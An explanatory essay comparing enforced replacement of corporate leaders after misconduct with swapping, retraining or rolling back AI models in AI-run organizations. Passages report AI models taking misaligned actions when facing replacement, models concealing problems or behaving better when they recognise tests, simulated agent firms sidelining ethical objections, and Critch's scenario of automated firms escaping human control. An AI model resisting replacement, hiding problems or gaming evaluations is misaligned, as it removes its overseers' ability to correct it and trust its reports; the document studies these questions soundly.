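# Replacing leaders to reform an organization after misconduct, and whether replacing or retraining AI systems would do the same

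## What enforced replacement of leaders is and who can order it

In an enforced replacement, an authority orders the removal of a company's executives or directors, or obtains it as a condition of a settlement, and successors are appointed. Regulators, prosecutors and courts have used it after serious misconduct at banks, drug makers, crypto exchanges and labor unions, expecting the organization to behave differently under new leaders. Where AI systems make most of an organization's operating decisions, the closest equivalent to dismissing the chief executive is to replace the AI model or retrain it. It isn't obvious that this would work better or worse than dismissing people.

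One example of enforced leadership replacement comes from February 2018, when the Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest US banking groups, acted against Wells Fargo, a bank that had opened millions of accounts its customers never asked for. Under the terms in the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank could not grow past its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. It would also replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. Every sitting director had to sign the consent order, a binding settlement that lists what the organization must do. The announcement gave dates for the departures but no names, and it left the bank to find the successors.

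### The legal routes

Bank regulators hold the most direct power. Section 1818 of title 12 of the US Code lets a regulator remove a person from office at an insured bank and prohibit that person from taking part in its affairs. The regulator serves a notice setting out the facts, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. Anyone who doesn't appear is treated as having consented to the order. While the order is in force, the person may not work at any insured bank, insured credit union or farm credit institution, or at the agencies that regulate them, and may not vote for a bank director. An exception for a particular job requires written consent from both the agency that issued the order and the new employer's regulator.

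Regulators can act faster when an officer or director faces criminal charges. A regulator may suspend one who is charged with a serious crime of dishonesty if keeping that person on could threaten depositors or public confidence, and it must remove one who is convicted of certain money-laundering offenses. If suspensions leave a national bank with no active directors, the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, appoints temporary ones. This power is unusual because most of the other routes let an authority remove leaders but not choose their replacements.

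A court bar applies to the person rather than the company. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, sues someone for securities fraud, a federal judge can bar that person from serving as an officer or director of any public company, for a term of years or for life, if their conduct shows they are unfit for such a post. Since 2002 the Commission has also been able to impose these bars in its own proceedings. A barred person may still run a private firm. Health care has a rough equivalent. The Department of Health and Human Services can exclude an executive from federal health programs, which makes it practically impossible for the head of a drug company to stay in the job.

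Plea agreements can be narrower still and exclude one named executive from one company, as the crypto exchange Binance's 2023 plea did with its founder, Changpeng Zhao. Terms like this seem to be rare. *Do Heads Roll?* (Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, 2018), a study of federal prosecutions of public companies, found that few agreements call for replacing a chief executive. Far more often, prosecutors settle for changes below the chief executive, such as a chief compliance officer who reports to the board.

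The most far-reaching form is a court trusteeship, in which a federal court puts an entire union under an official it chooses. Courts can do this under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against organized crime. According to the Association for Union Democracy's *What to Know About Federal RICO Monitorship?*, these cases often end instead in a settlement that gives court-appointed monitors access to the union's books and the power to remove officers who break the law, violate members' rights or associate with organized crime figures. Meanwhile, the union's executive board often keeps running daily business, including bargaining. The Teamsters, a large US union, had a monitorship that grew out of a settlement in the late 1980s and ended in 2020. The settlement also let members elect the top officers directly, where delegates had chosen them before.

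Corporate monitors have less power than those union monitors. A corporate monitor is an independent person or firm that reports to an authority on whether a company is keeping its promises to reform, but can't fire anyone. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb had a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file criminal charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions for a set time. Garrett and colleagues report that in 2006, after new misconduct came to light, the company's monitor asked for the chief executive to be replaced. The board dismissed the chief executive. This was formally the board's decision, but a board in this position knows that the prosecutors who receive the monitor's reports can revive the charges.

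### What the Justice Department credits

US prosecutors reward companies for replacing leaders more often than they order them to do it. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the standing guidance for federal prosecutors, lists eleven factors to consider in deciding whether to charge a company. One is the company's remedial action, which includes efforts "to replace responsible management" as well as improving the compliance program, disciplining wrongdoers and paying restitution. In most cases no single factor determines the decision, so dismissing a chief executive strengthens a company's case for leniency but does not guarantee it.

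Replacing leaders also affects how much a company's past misconduct counts against it. Recidivism, meaning new misconduct by an organization that an authority has already sanctioned, weighs most heavily when the earlier misconduct involved the same personnel or happened under the same management. Criminal cases settled more than ten years before the new misconduct generally count for less, as do civil and regulatory cases settled more than five years before it. The Department also disfavors a second deferred prosecution agreement, especially when the same officers or executives are involved. It reasons that old or distant conduct may reveal less about the company's present culture. That presumption seems sensible, but it would take data to show whether new managers make recidivism less likely.

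A separate policy governs when prosecutors will decline to bring a case. The May 2025 version, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, covered only the Criminal Division. A company qualified if it disclosed the misconduct voluntarily, cooperated fully, remediated in good time and had no aggravating circumstances. Remediation meant finding and fixing root causes, running an effective compliance program, keeping proper business records and disciplining the people responsible, including those who supervised the area where the crime occurred. The policy did not list new top management as part of remediation. In March 2026 the Department of Justice replaced it with a policy for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The remediation standards stayed the same, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever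 Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

The treatment of recidivism changed in 2026. In 2025 an earlier criminal case was an aggravating circumstance only if it was less than five years old and also concerned similar misconduct by the same entity. The 2026 wording, which appears in Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Issues Unified Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), covers a case "either within the last five years or otherwise based on similar misconduct", so either condition is now enough. A similar offense from fifteen years ago, under executives who have since retired, can keep a company from getting a declination, although prosecutors still have the discretion to grant one. The clause applies to the entity and makes no exception for a change of management, which is somewhat at odds with the older guidance to give more weight to conduct under the same managers.

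A company that cooperated and remediated may miss a declination because its good-faith report didn't technically qualify or because of aggravating factors. It can then expect 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range and no monitor. In the 2025 version, the discount was fixed at 75 percent. In other cases the discount is at most 50 percent.

A company with new leaders can also avoid a monitor in cases outside that bargain. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors that where the misconduct happened under different leaders, they should consider whether the change in leadership or culture, together with the company's other improvements, is enough to prevent a repeat. The memo also directs them to consider whether new controls have been in place long enough to show that they work, and a company's leaders must personally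 certify its compliance program when the agreement ends. Even so, a company that changes its leaders may for that reason escape the outside scrutiny that would reveal whether the change had worked.

### Who forced the change, and how many people left

Board-led replacement is removal by a company's own board, often under outside pressure but without a legal order. Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, also stepped down without an order in 2016, after civil enforcement and hostile hearings in Congress. The departures of the four directors in 2018 are harder to classify, but they can fairly, if only barely, be called enforced. Wells Fargo (2018) described the consent order in terms of plans due within 60 days, third-party reviews and a limit on growth. The bank called the departures a "planned refreshment" of its board, as Mortgage Professional America's *Fed restricts Wells Fargo’s growth*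 reported, while the Federal Reserve put them in the headline of its own announcement.

Findings about voluntary removals don't automatically apply to ordered ones, or the reverse. A board that chooses to dismiss its chief executive may already have resolved to change much else, and any later improvement could come from that resolve rather than from the new chief executive. A board acting under orders may do the minimum. The justice policies above make the distinction less clear, because they reward boards for removing leaders without an order.

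Most of the legal powers apply to individual leaders. When one executive is removed, that person's colleagues remain, along with the pay plan, the sales targets and the middle managers who learned what the old boss liked to hear. The successor may be an insider or someone hired from outside. Removing a whole leadership is much rarer and takes something like a RICO trusteeship or the suspension of a bank's entire board. It removes more of the people who tolerated the misconduct, but also more of those who know how the organization works.

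### When reform counts as lasting

"Reform" can mean almost anything unless somebody sets a test for it beforehand. Under a usable test, an organization has reformed if it commits no comparable misconduct for several years, an outsider has tested its controls, and its conduct stays good after supervision ends.

It can be hard to say whether later misconduct is comparable to the earlier case. In June 2025 House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) published a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters urged the Federal Reserve to restore the growth limit it had just lifted from Wells Fargo. They cited three actions by other regulators in the previous nine months, over money-laundering controls, fraud on a payment network and the handling of investment clients' cash. One was a lawsuit, and so only an allegation. None concerned accounts that customers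 hadn't asked for. Whether the actions show that the bank is unreformed depends on whether one looks for the same offense or the same underlying weakness. The Justice Department's guidance suggests a reasonable middle course, counting later misconduct as comparable if it is similar in kind to the earlier case or shares a root cause with it.

Five years is a sensible minimum, if only because prosecutors use the same period to decide what counts as recent. It may be too short, since the sales strategy behind Wells Fargo's false accounts ran for nearly two decades.

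Outside testing guards against a company writing good policies and then ignoring them. When the Justice Department decides whether to require a monitor, it asks prosecutors to distinguish controls the company has tested from those it has only adopted, though the company may do this testing itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) went further with Wells Fargo, ending its action only after two third-party reviews.

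Short follow-ups miss the requirement about supervision. Deferred prosecution agreements usually run for two or three years, and the company faces pending criminal charges throughout. Good behavior during that time is weak evidence of how the company will behave later. But misconduct is also more likely to be discovered while a company is closely watched, so a clean record after the monitor leaves may partly reflect reduced scrutiny. Independent testing of controls helps because it doesn't rely on somebody catching a violation, though no test removes this problem entirely.

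### What runs an AI-run organization

The law on removing leaders is written for human leaders. The Department of Justice guidance is based on the premise that "a corporation can only act through natural persons". The industry-wide ban in section 1818 applies to individuals, unless the regulator specifically finds that it should cover a business. An AI model is neither an individual nor a business, so an authority that wanted to remove one would probably have to order the organization to stop using it, much as a consent order requires a bank to change its controls.

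An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make or carry out most operating decisions on behalf of human principals, the people entitled to direct it, such as its owners, its board or a public authority. Its central component is a model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer has adjusted through training until the system gives useful output. On its own, a model only takes in text and other data and produces more text and data. Its weights ordinarily stay unchanged between uses, so any information it needs from an earlier use has to be supplied again as input.

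An ordinary computer program connects the AI model to its instructions, records and tools. Suppose a wholesaler has an AI system handle its purchasing, and a supplier emails to ask for early payment. The program collects the owners' standing instructions (keep costs down, never pay before delivery without approval), recent messages and any stored notes about the supplier. It adds the email and passes everything to the model. The model may respond with a request to use a tool, such as the payment system. If the model has permission, the program makes the payment, records the result and waits for the next event. A larger organization might run hundreds of these loops at once, many on the same model with different instructions, so that one agent buys, another sells and a third checks the invoices.

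Misconduct in such an organization could therefore have several sources. Training may have given the model a habit of cutting corners. The owners' instructions may reward savings so heavily that an obedient model cheats suppliers. Or a note may remain on file from an earlier decision, for example that the auditor only samples invoices above $10,000, and every later model will read it. Any of these can cause drift, which means that the conduct of an organization or an AI agent moves away from the goal its principals set.

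Swapping means replacing the AI model now in use with a different one. It can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file. The new model has its own weights, but it inherits the old model's instructions, message history, stored notes, files, open commitments and tools unless somebody clears them out. In that respect it resembles a successor hired from outside who takes over while the old sales targets are still in place.

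Retraining keeps the existing model and changes its behavior through further training. Developers typically show the model examples of the conduct they want, or score its answers and adjust its weights to make the better ones more likely. Much of what the model learned before remains, which makes retraining cheaper than building a new model but also makes it uncertain how deep the change goes. Rewriting the model's instructions differs from retraining because it doesn't change the weights.

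Rollback returns an AI system to an earlier version. It has no human counterpart, because a board can't restore a chief executive to an earlier state. Rollback helps if a recent update introduced the fault, but not if the earlier version has the same fault. Restoring an older model also doesn't delete the notes that the newer one wrote, so somebody has to decide separately what to do with them.

Replacing one AI model can also be the equivalent of removing all of an organization's leaders. If every agent in the wholesaler's business runs on the same model, one swap replaces the buyer, the seller and the invoice checker together, perhaps in an afternoon, but leaves the files where they were.

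## How replacing leaders could reform an organization, and which effects could carry over to AI

An authority might force out a chief executive to remove someone prone to misconduct, make executives elsewhere more careful, end a cover-up, let a successor change how the company works, or convince staff and investors that the company has changed. All of these effects depend on facts about human leaders, and some of those facts don't hold for AI models.

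### Removing someone prone to misconduct

Organizations may cheat more when their leaders are more willing to cheat. This is hard to show with real companies, because a board that cares little about ethics may also pick a chief executive who cares little about them. So d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017), in *Do leaders affect ethical conduct?*, assigned leaders to laboratory groups at random. Each group member rolled a die in private and reported the result as their "performance". Higher reports earned more money for the member and the group, and the groups competed for a share of the profits. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. Leaders handed out bonuses and sent messages. A separate task measured the leaders' honesty, but group members didn't know the result.

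Groups with honest leaders and groups with dishonest leaders both started out nearly honest. Weber (2015), one of the experimenters, reported in *The Economics of Effective Leadership* that the average report rose over ten rounds by 31 percent under dishonest leaders and by 18 percent under honest ones. The dishonest leaders tied bonuses more closely to high reports and sent more messages encouraging them. On these figures, an honest leader would have prevented less than half of the increase. Weber attributes the rest to the honest groups repeatedly losing to the dishonest ones, until the honest leaders began to encourage high reports too. In a second experiment, without direct competition, the leader's character still mattered, but less. Neither experiment changed leaders partway through, so they don't show whether a group that has learned to cheat will stop when an honest leader takes over.

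A leader's character presumably matters more when the leader makes more of the decisions. Weber describes a study of national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed after these deaths, and it changed more in countries where the leader had more autocratic power. By that logic, the choice of model should matter a great deal in an AI-run organization, where copies of one model may fill every post.

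An AI model also has dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in what it does, and replacing the model removes them completely. A new model is also easier to examine in advance than a new leader. A board can interview a candidate and call former colleagues, but it can't watch the candidate run the company many times under temptation, whereas a model can be tested repeatedly in simulations of the job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave copies of one model different jobs in simulated consulting firms and software teams. They ran each consulting scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times, and separately tested 90 ways of organizing the consulting firm. Such tests help only if they resemble the real work, and if the model doesn't recognize them as tests and behave better than usual.

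The new model may not be much of an outsider, though. A developer may train two models on much of the same text using very similar methods, and one model's traits can pass to another through training data. Replacing one with the other is somewhat like promoting the deputy. A model from a different developer is closer to an outside hire, although developers also use a lot of the same public text.

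### Deterring other leaders

Dismissing one executive can also change the behavior of others who see it happen, even if they aren't especially honest, as long as they want to keep their jobs.

AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Building in those values could backfire, because an agent that cares about its own money may come into conflict with its principals, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. Developers may also not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business, and people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). Agents that treat the law as a reason in itself, and so comply without a threat, are more promising, according to the paper.

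*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers a counterargument from economics, using a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can either buy or steal the zinc it needs. If the punishment for stealing would leave the system worse off than buying, it buys. The threat must be credible, which means people must be better off punishing the theft than tolerating it. This works even if the AI has no conscience, and it may work even if the AI has no feelings. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, defines an agent's goals purely by behavior, as the outcomes its actions tend to bring about, whether or not it feels anything when those outcomes don't occur. In principle, then, a penalty could deter any system that plans ahead, if the penalty would leave it with less of what it is pursuing.

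This argument applies poorly to dismissing an AI model. A model whose only goal is to process today's invoices loses nothing if another model takes over tomorrow. A model with longer-term goals might have a reason to avoid replacement, since it could no longer pursue them, but it could try to prevent the replacement instead of behaving well. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) provides some evidence of this, acknowledging that in tests some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse.

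Some sanctions suit AI agents better. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists penalties in the reward signal, limits on an agent's memory, tools and communication, and exclusion from the network where agents interact. But these work mostly by changing or restricting the agent that misbehaved. News of a firing can deter other executives, but a penalty during one model's training has no effect on a model trained elsewhere. Deterrence probably works better on the people involved. For example, a developer that loses customers because a regulator ordered its model withdrawn has good reason to test the next one more carefully.

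### Ending concealment

People who took part in misconduct have reasons to hide it. A successor has less to lose from disclosing it and may want to do so early, while people still blame the predecessor. This applies only if the successor wasn't involved, which is a reason against promoting someone who attended the same meetings as the predecessor.

A newly installed AI model has no past actions of its own to cover up. But the old model may have concealed things because its instructions penalized bad news, or because its training rewarded reports that looked good. The new model gets the same instructions and may have had similar training. The people who wrote the instructions are also still there, and may have more to hide than any model.

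If the organization kept complete logs and the old model still exists, investigators can give the model the same messages and files it had before the misconduct and see how often it does the same thing again. They can then change a single instruction and repeat the test. They can't do this with a dismissed executive, who can only give an account of what happened.

If one copy of a model pays the invoices and another checks them, both may overlook the same fraud. A new model may well notice what the old one missed, but if it fills both roles, its two copies may both miss some other fraud. Using another developer's model for the checking would be safer.

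### A mandate to change pay, staff and rules

A new chief executive can cancel the old sales targets without admitting a mistake, and the staff expect changes anyway. In the die-rolling experiment, leaders influenced their groups through bonuses and messages. A successor could use both to encourage honesty, though this may take persistence. In an 18-round experiment Weber describes, groups almost always settled into low effort over the first six rounds. Higher pay then immediately raised effort to about 60 percent of the maximum, but effort gradually fell back to around 20 percent. In some other experiments Weber reviews, a leader's words had as much effect as pay, or more.

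Installing a new model doesn't give it a mandate to reform the organization. Its owners set its targets, permissions and tools, and letting the model rewrite them would be unwise. Any mandate belongs to the people who ordered the replacement, and they can change the model and leave everything else alone. A human candidate, by contrast, can refuse the job unless the board agrees to reforms.

If the principals want change, an AI-run organization should resist it less. New instructions can reach every agent at once, and if a new model fills every post, no middle managers remain to wait for the new leader to give up. But any fault in the new model would also appear in every post at once, with no experienced staff to notice it.

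Instructions can change how a group of AI agents behaves even when no agent is replaced. Shen and colleagues told some agents in their simulated consulting firms to ignore ethics and varied how many got this instruction. Firms with fewer such agents wrote proposals that were more ethical but less effective commercially.

### Signaling change to staff and investors

People can also take a dismissal as a sign that the rules have changed. Most of the research on this effect is about investors. In *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) measured how the stock market reacted when companies changed their chief executive after a material restatement of their accounts. Companies that brought in an outsider had a gain of 3.85 percent. Investors reacted worst when the company appointed an interim chief executive or named no successor.

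A later study by an overlapping team, Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021), found that after a failure of integrity, investors welcomed both outsiders and interim appointments but disliked promotions from within. After a failure of competence, they welcomed outsiders and were indifferent to interim appointments and internal promotions. The earlier and later findings agree about outsiders but conflict about interim leaders, at least if misstated accounts count as a failure of integrity.

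Share prices measure what investors believe, which may be wrong. *Meet the new boss*, a thesis on listed US companies, found no significant fall in repeat misconduct after a chief executive's dismissal. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disputes the common academic assumption that forcing out a failing chief executive is a sign of good oversight by the board.

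For reform, the effect on staff matters more. A branch manager who knows that the last boss was dismissed over fake accounts may stop asking for them. AI agents don't draw that lesson from a replacement unless somebody puts the news into their instructions or files. Human employees, customers and regulators might draw a lesson from the replacement of an AI model, but it is a weak signal because it costs so little. Dismissing a chief executive is expensive and disruptive, so a board that plans no reform has some reason to avoid it, whereas organizations routinely replace AI models to get better performance. Outsiders would learn more from published test results for the new model than from the replacement itself.

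### Misconduct that doesn't depend on the leader

The case against replacing leaders is that the causes of misconduct often remain after they leave. These include the pay plan, the sales targets, and routines that new employees learn from the people already following them. The middle managers who stay also decide what the new chief executive hears. In some markets, a company that behaves well loses customers to rivals that don't, as happened to the honest groups in the die-rolling experiment.

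Market pressure can affect AI models in a similar way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models from different developers, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They then trained the models on the versions that simulated customers, voters and readers chose over competing ones. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 percent to as much as 1.4 percent, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell.

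Most of these rates are low, and the audiences were simulated. Still, two models with different origins mostly changed in the same direction under the same pressure. The pressure worked through training, so a new model whose weights stay fixed wouldn't develop the behavior this way. But owners who try several models and keep the one that sells most could get a similar result.

Shen and colleagues' simulated firms show how misconduct can arise from the way an organization divides its work. The consulting scenarios came from real enforcement cases. In one, a regional bank wants to raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending. The researchers compared single agents with firms of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.1. The firms' proposals were better for business but less ethical. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from firms gave the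 firms' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

Transcripts suggest why. A manager agent split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored these agents and then left them off later emails. In a software task, one agent asked another to approve a design that maximized misinformation. The second agent approved it despite having built a more balanced version itself.

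The researchers then repeated the experiment with a newer model from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to a test of swapping. They fitted an equation with three effects on the score:

score = β₁ × (firm) + β₂ × (new model) + β₃ × (firm and new model)

Here β₁ is the difference between a firm and a single agent with the old model, β₂ is the effect of the new model on a single agent, and β₃ is how much the new model changes that difference. If misconduct came entirely from how the firm was organized, β₃ would be about zero. If the new model eliminated the difference between the firm and the single agent, β₃ would cancel out β₁.

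With the new model, the ethics penalty for working as a team shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting scenarios and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about treating sepsis patients on a limited budget. In a task about recommending news articles, the penalty stayed at 0.142. The new model raised the scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.213 in that task, so the teams improved, but working as a team still made their conduct worse.

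Swapping models worked better there than the structural argument would lead us to expect. In two of the three settings, most of what looked like an organizational fault depended on which model filled the roles. GPT-4.1, from a different developer, showed no overall gap, but only because its single agents scored low on ethics too. The newer Claude model also had an easier start than a real successor would, because it didn't have to take over the old model's records.

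### Scapegoating and the illusion of leadership

Scapegoating means blaming one person for a shared failure, whose removal spares everyone else from having to change. The scapegoat may well be guilty of something. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* found that investors respond well to either scapegoating or a clear signal of change, but less well to a mixture of the two. A board can therefore satisfy the stock market without reforming anything.

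People may also blame the leader in good faith and be wrong. Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, tested this with a game in which a group does only as well as its least hardworking member. In a simplified version that Weber later used to explain the game, each player chooses an effort e between 0 and 100. If the lowest effort in the group is m, the player earns

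100 + 2m − e

Everyone earns 200 if all players choose 100 (full effort), and 100 if all choose 0. A player who chooses 100 while someone else chooses 0 earns nothing, so full effort makes sense only for players who trust everyone else to choose it too. Small groups almost always reach full effort, but large groups rarely do.

The experiment ran for eight rounds. After the second, a randomly chosen participant gave a short speech urging the others to make a high effort. Effort rose in both small and large groups, but in the end the small groups succeeded and the large ones failed, as the researchers had predicted from group size alone. Participants rated the leaders of small and large groups equally right after the speech, but by the end they rated the leaders of small groups almost 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale. In a second experiment, participants could vote to replace their leader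 at a small cost to themselves. Large groups did so more often, even though the next leader would have faced the same difficulty.

Weber mentions similar patterns outside the laboratory. Voters reward and punish US governors for economic changes caused by the world price of oil, and the pay of oil company executives moves with that price too.

The game was about effort rather than misconduct, and its leaders could only give one speech. Real chief executives control pay and promotions, and in the die-rolling experiment, where leaders controlled bonuses, their character made a difference. But the game does show that public demand for a leader's removal is poor evidence that the leader caused the problem.

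An AI model is easier to scapegoat than a human leader because it won't sue, ask for severance or testify about who set the targets. If owners' demand for savings led an obedient model to cheat suppliers, they can blame and replace the model without changing the demand. But it is also easier to test whether the blame is fair, because someone can put several different models in the same position. If they all cheat, the owners' demand is the likely cause.

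### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch generalized the structural argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to keep one person from going.

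Critch applies the idea to a fictional economy called the Production Web. Software takes over the management of companies, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mainly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, which Critch explains by a control loop, a feedback that keeps a process on course. Here the loop is competition, which weeds out whoever slows production down. Under these conditions, fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company wouldn't be enough to change the outcome.

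*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a milder version of the same worry. People can gradually lose their say because full automation is faster and more efficient, even if each transfer of decisions to AI agents looks reasonable and stays under control.

Forcing out a chief executive is an intervention on a single agent. If customers go to whichever bank sells most aggressively, a new chief executive faces the same choice between selling just as aggressively and losing business, and so would an AI model with the same targets. But Critch argues that it is worth intervening on both agents and structures. Some processes that continue after individuals are replaced are also useful, such as the routines that keep highly reliable organizations safe. Lasting reform may depend on such a process, because the reform also has to survive the reformer's departure.

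One objection from other AI safety researchers when the essay appeared was that the companies in the stories simply have badly aligned AI. An automated chief executive that truly served its shareholders would warn the board about where things were heading, and it wouldn't put the company's resources beyond their reach. Critch replied that the board itself would tell the system to check in less often, because consultation slows the company down. Each board might wish the others would stop, but they might not manage to agree on it. The critics answered that a system which drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a textbook case of misalignment.

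They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure would be. The critics thought that a company could keep decent values for a very long time and still compete. If it reinvested 95 percent of its income and its rivals 99 percent, it would still have at least about half of its original share after the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. A few powerful governments could also step in before a catastrophe. Their argument seems convincing for slow differences in growth, but less so for a market in which a company can win customers this quarter by cheating, which is closer to ordinary corporate misconduct.

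The argument is also hard to test. The stories are fiction, and after similar scandals under two successive leaders, anyone can say that the process didn't depend on either of them. For the claim to be useful, its proponents have to specify the control loop in advance and predict what would happen if someone removed it.

### What each view predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen after a replacement.

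| Explanation | In companies | In AI-run organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement removes a bad disposition | Misconduct falls even if pay and targets stay the same | A different model behaves better with the same instructions and files |
| It deters others | Misconduct also falls at companies that kept their leaders | Developers and owners test more carefully; other models don't change |
| It ends concealment | Reported misconduct rises at first and then falls | The new model reports old problems that its predecessor left out |
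| It provides a mandate | Misconduct falls only where pay, staff or rules also change | A swap helps only if the principals also change instructions or permissions |
| It signals change | Investors react at once; conduct improves only if staff believe the signal | People may react, but the agents don't |
| The causes are structural | Misconduct continues under new leaders, and changing incentives works even under the old ones | Models from different developers behave alike in the same position |

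If recorded violations rise after a leader is dismissed, the new leader may be no better than the old one, or may be reporting violations that the old one hid. An improvement is often just as hard to interpret, because an authority that forces out a chief executive usually demands new controls at the same time. The most informative cases are those in which only the leader or only the incentives changed. Such cases are rare among companies, but researchers can create them with AI models by replacing the model and keeping the files, or by clearing the files and keeping the model.

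## Statistical studies of companies that changed chief executives after misconduct

Large samples can show what usually follows a change of chief executive, which a single case cannot. They provide less evidence about replacements forced on a company from outside, because few settlements with prosecutors require a company to dismiss its chief executive. In nearly all the departures in these studies, the board led the change or the chief executive left voluntarily.

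### How often chief executives leave

Garrett and colleagues compared 109 US public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2000 and 2014 with about 2,800 companies that faced no prosecution. Twenty-five of the 109 chief executives, or about 23 percent, left in the year of the settlement, roughly twice the normal rate. The increase disappeared when the researchers assigned the prosecuted companies random prosecution dates in place of the real ones, so it wasn't just that these companies change leaders often. In the data up to 2010, forced departures made up about two-thirds of the increase.

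The rise looks smaller over a longer period. Departures were also fairly common in the two years before the settlement, with 19 and 16, but fell to eight and six in the two years after it. The five-year total was 74, compared with the roughly 61 expected at these companies at the usual rate of about 12 percent a year. Prosecution seems to affect both the timing and the number of chief executive departures.

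The companies that kept their chief executives didn't cut those executives' pay. Garrett and colleagues also report a jump in bonuses at these companies, but their estimate is too imprecise to support that claim. Its t-statistic, which compares an estimate with its margin of error, is 1.09, and researchers usually want about 2. A jump would fit a federal prosecutor's complaint that after a settlement "the CEO even gets a raise." The chief executives who left were paid an average of $10.8 million in the year they left, up from $6.0 million the year before, probably because of severance. Prosecutors charged the chief executives of only six of the 109 companies.

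Boards react more strongly to personal scandals than to financial ones. *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025) compared 59 cases of personal misconduct, such as affairs with subordinates or faked credentials, with 324 financial scandals, as Greenhalgh reported in *Research* (2025). Chief executives were five times as likely to lose their jobs over a personal scandal as over a financial one, according to the University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal*. Good company results helped them keep their jobs after a financial scandal but made little difference after a personal one.

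One of the researchers, Michael Nalick, wrote in the University of Denver's *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows* that roughly half of the chief executives in financial scandals keep their jobs. If the other half leave, the figure of five times can't be a ratio of percentages, because five times 50% is more than 100%. It may refer to odds, in which case about five in six leave after a personal scandal, or only to outright firings.

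Some chief executives leave before there is any scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) usually investigates in private, and *Jumping Ship* (Holzman, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined chief executive departures while the public was unaware of an investigation. Chief executives were more likely to leave in the months before an investigation became public. If the investigation never became public, departures rose soon after it began. Those who left early found new jobs as often as their peers at companies the SEC hadn't investigated.

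These early exits weaken deterrence, because a chief executive who expects trouble can avoid most of the damage to their career. They can also lead researchers to misclassify companies. If a chief executive leaves quietly in March and the investigation becomes public in June, the company may appear to have kept its leader through the scandal. Including such companies in the comparison group makes any effect of replacement look smaller than it is.

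### Estimating a chief executive's own effect

Before asking whether a replacement helps, it is worth asking whether chief executives make much difference to misconduct at all. The usual method splits a company's record into parts:

violations = company effect + chief executive effect + year effect + measured traits + chance

The company effect covers whatever stays constant at a company, such as being in a dangerous industry. The year effect covers changes that affect every company, such as a stricter regulator. Measured traits include size and profitability.

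Researchers can separate the first two parts by studying chief executives who change companies. Suppose company A has six violations a year under one chief executive and four under her successor. She moves to company B, where violations rise from three a year to five. Both changes suggest that she adds about two violations a year compared with the other people who held those jobs. Researchers can also estimate the effect of a chief executive who never moves, provided that other chief executives' moves link that person's company to others in the data.

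In the doctoral dissertation *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, Kutter (2022) applied this method to 28,590 violations at US public companies between 2000 and 2018, with penalties totaling about $57 billion. The data came from Violation Tracker, a database of enforcement actions by more than 50 federal agencies. Chief executives affected whether a company broke the rules, how often, and how large the penalties were. Chief executives accounted for at least 56 percent of the explained variation in the number of violations.

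That figure is a share of the explained variation, which is only the part of the differences between records that the whole equation can account for. If the equation explained half of all the variation, chief executives would account for about 28 percent of the total.

A second study in the dissertation, written with Katharina Weiß, shows how much this matters. It examined restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, and SEC enforcement over false accounts. Chief executives accounted for 27 percent of the explained variation, but adding them to a simpler equation raised the explained share of all variation by only 3.8 percentage points.

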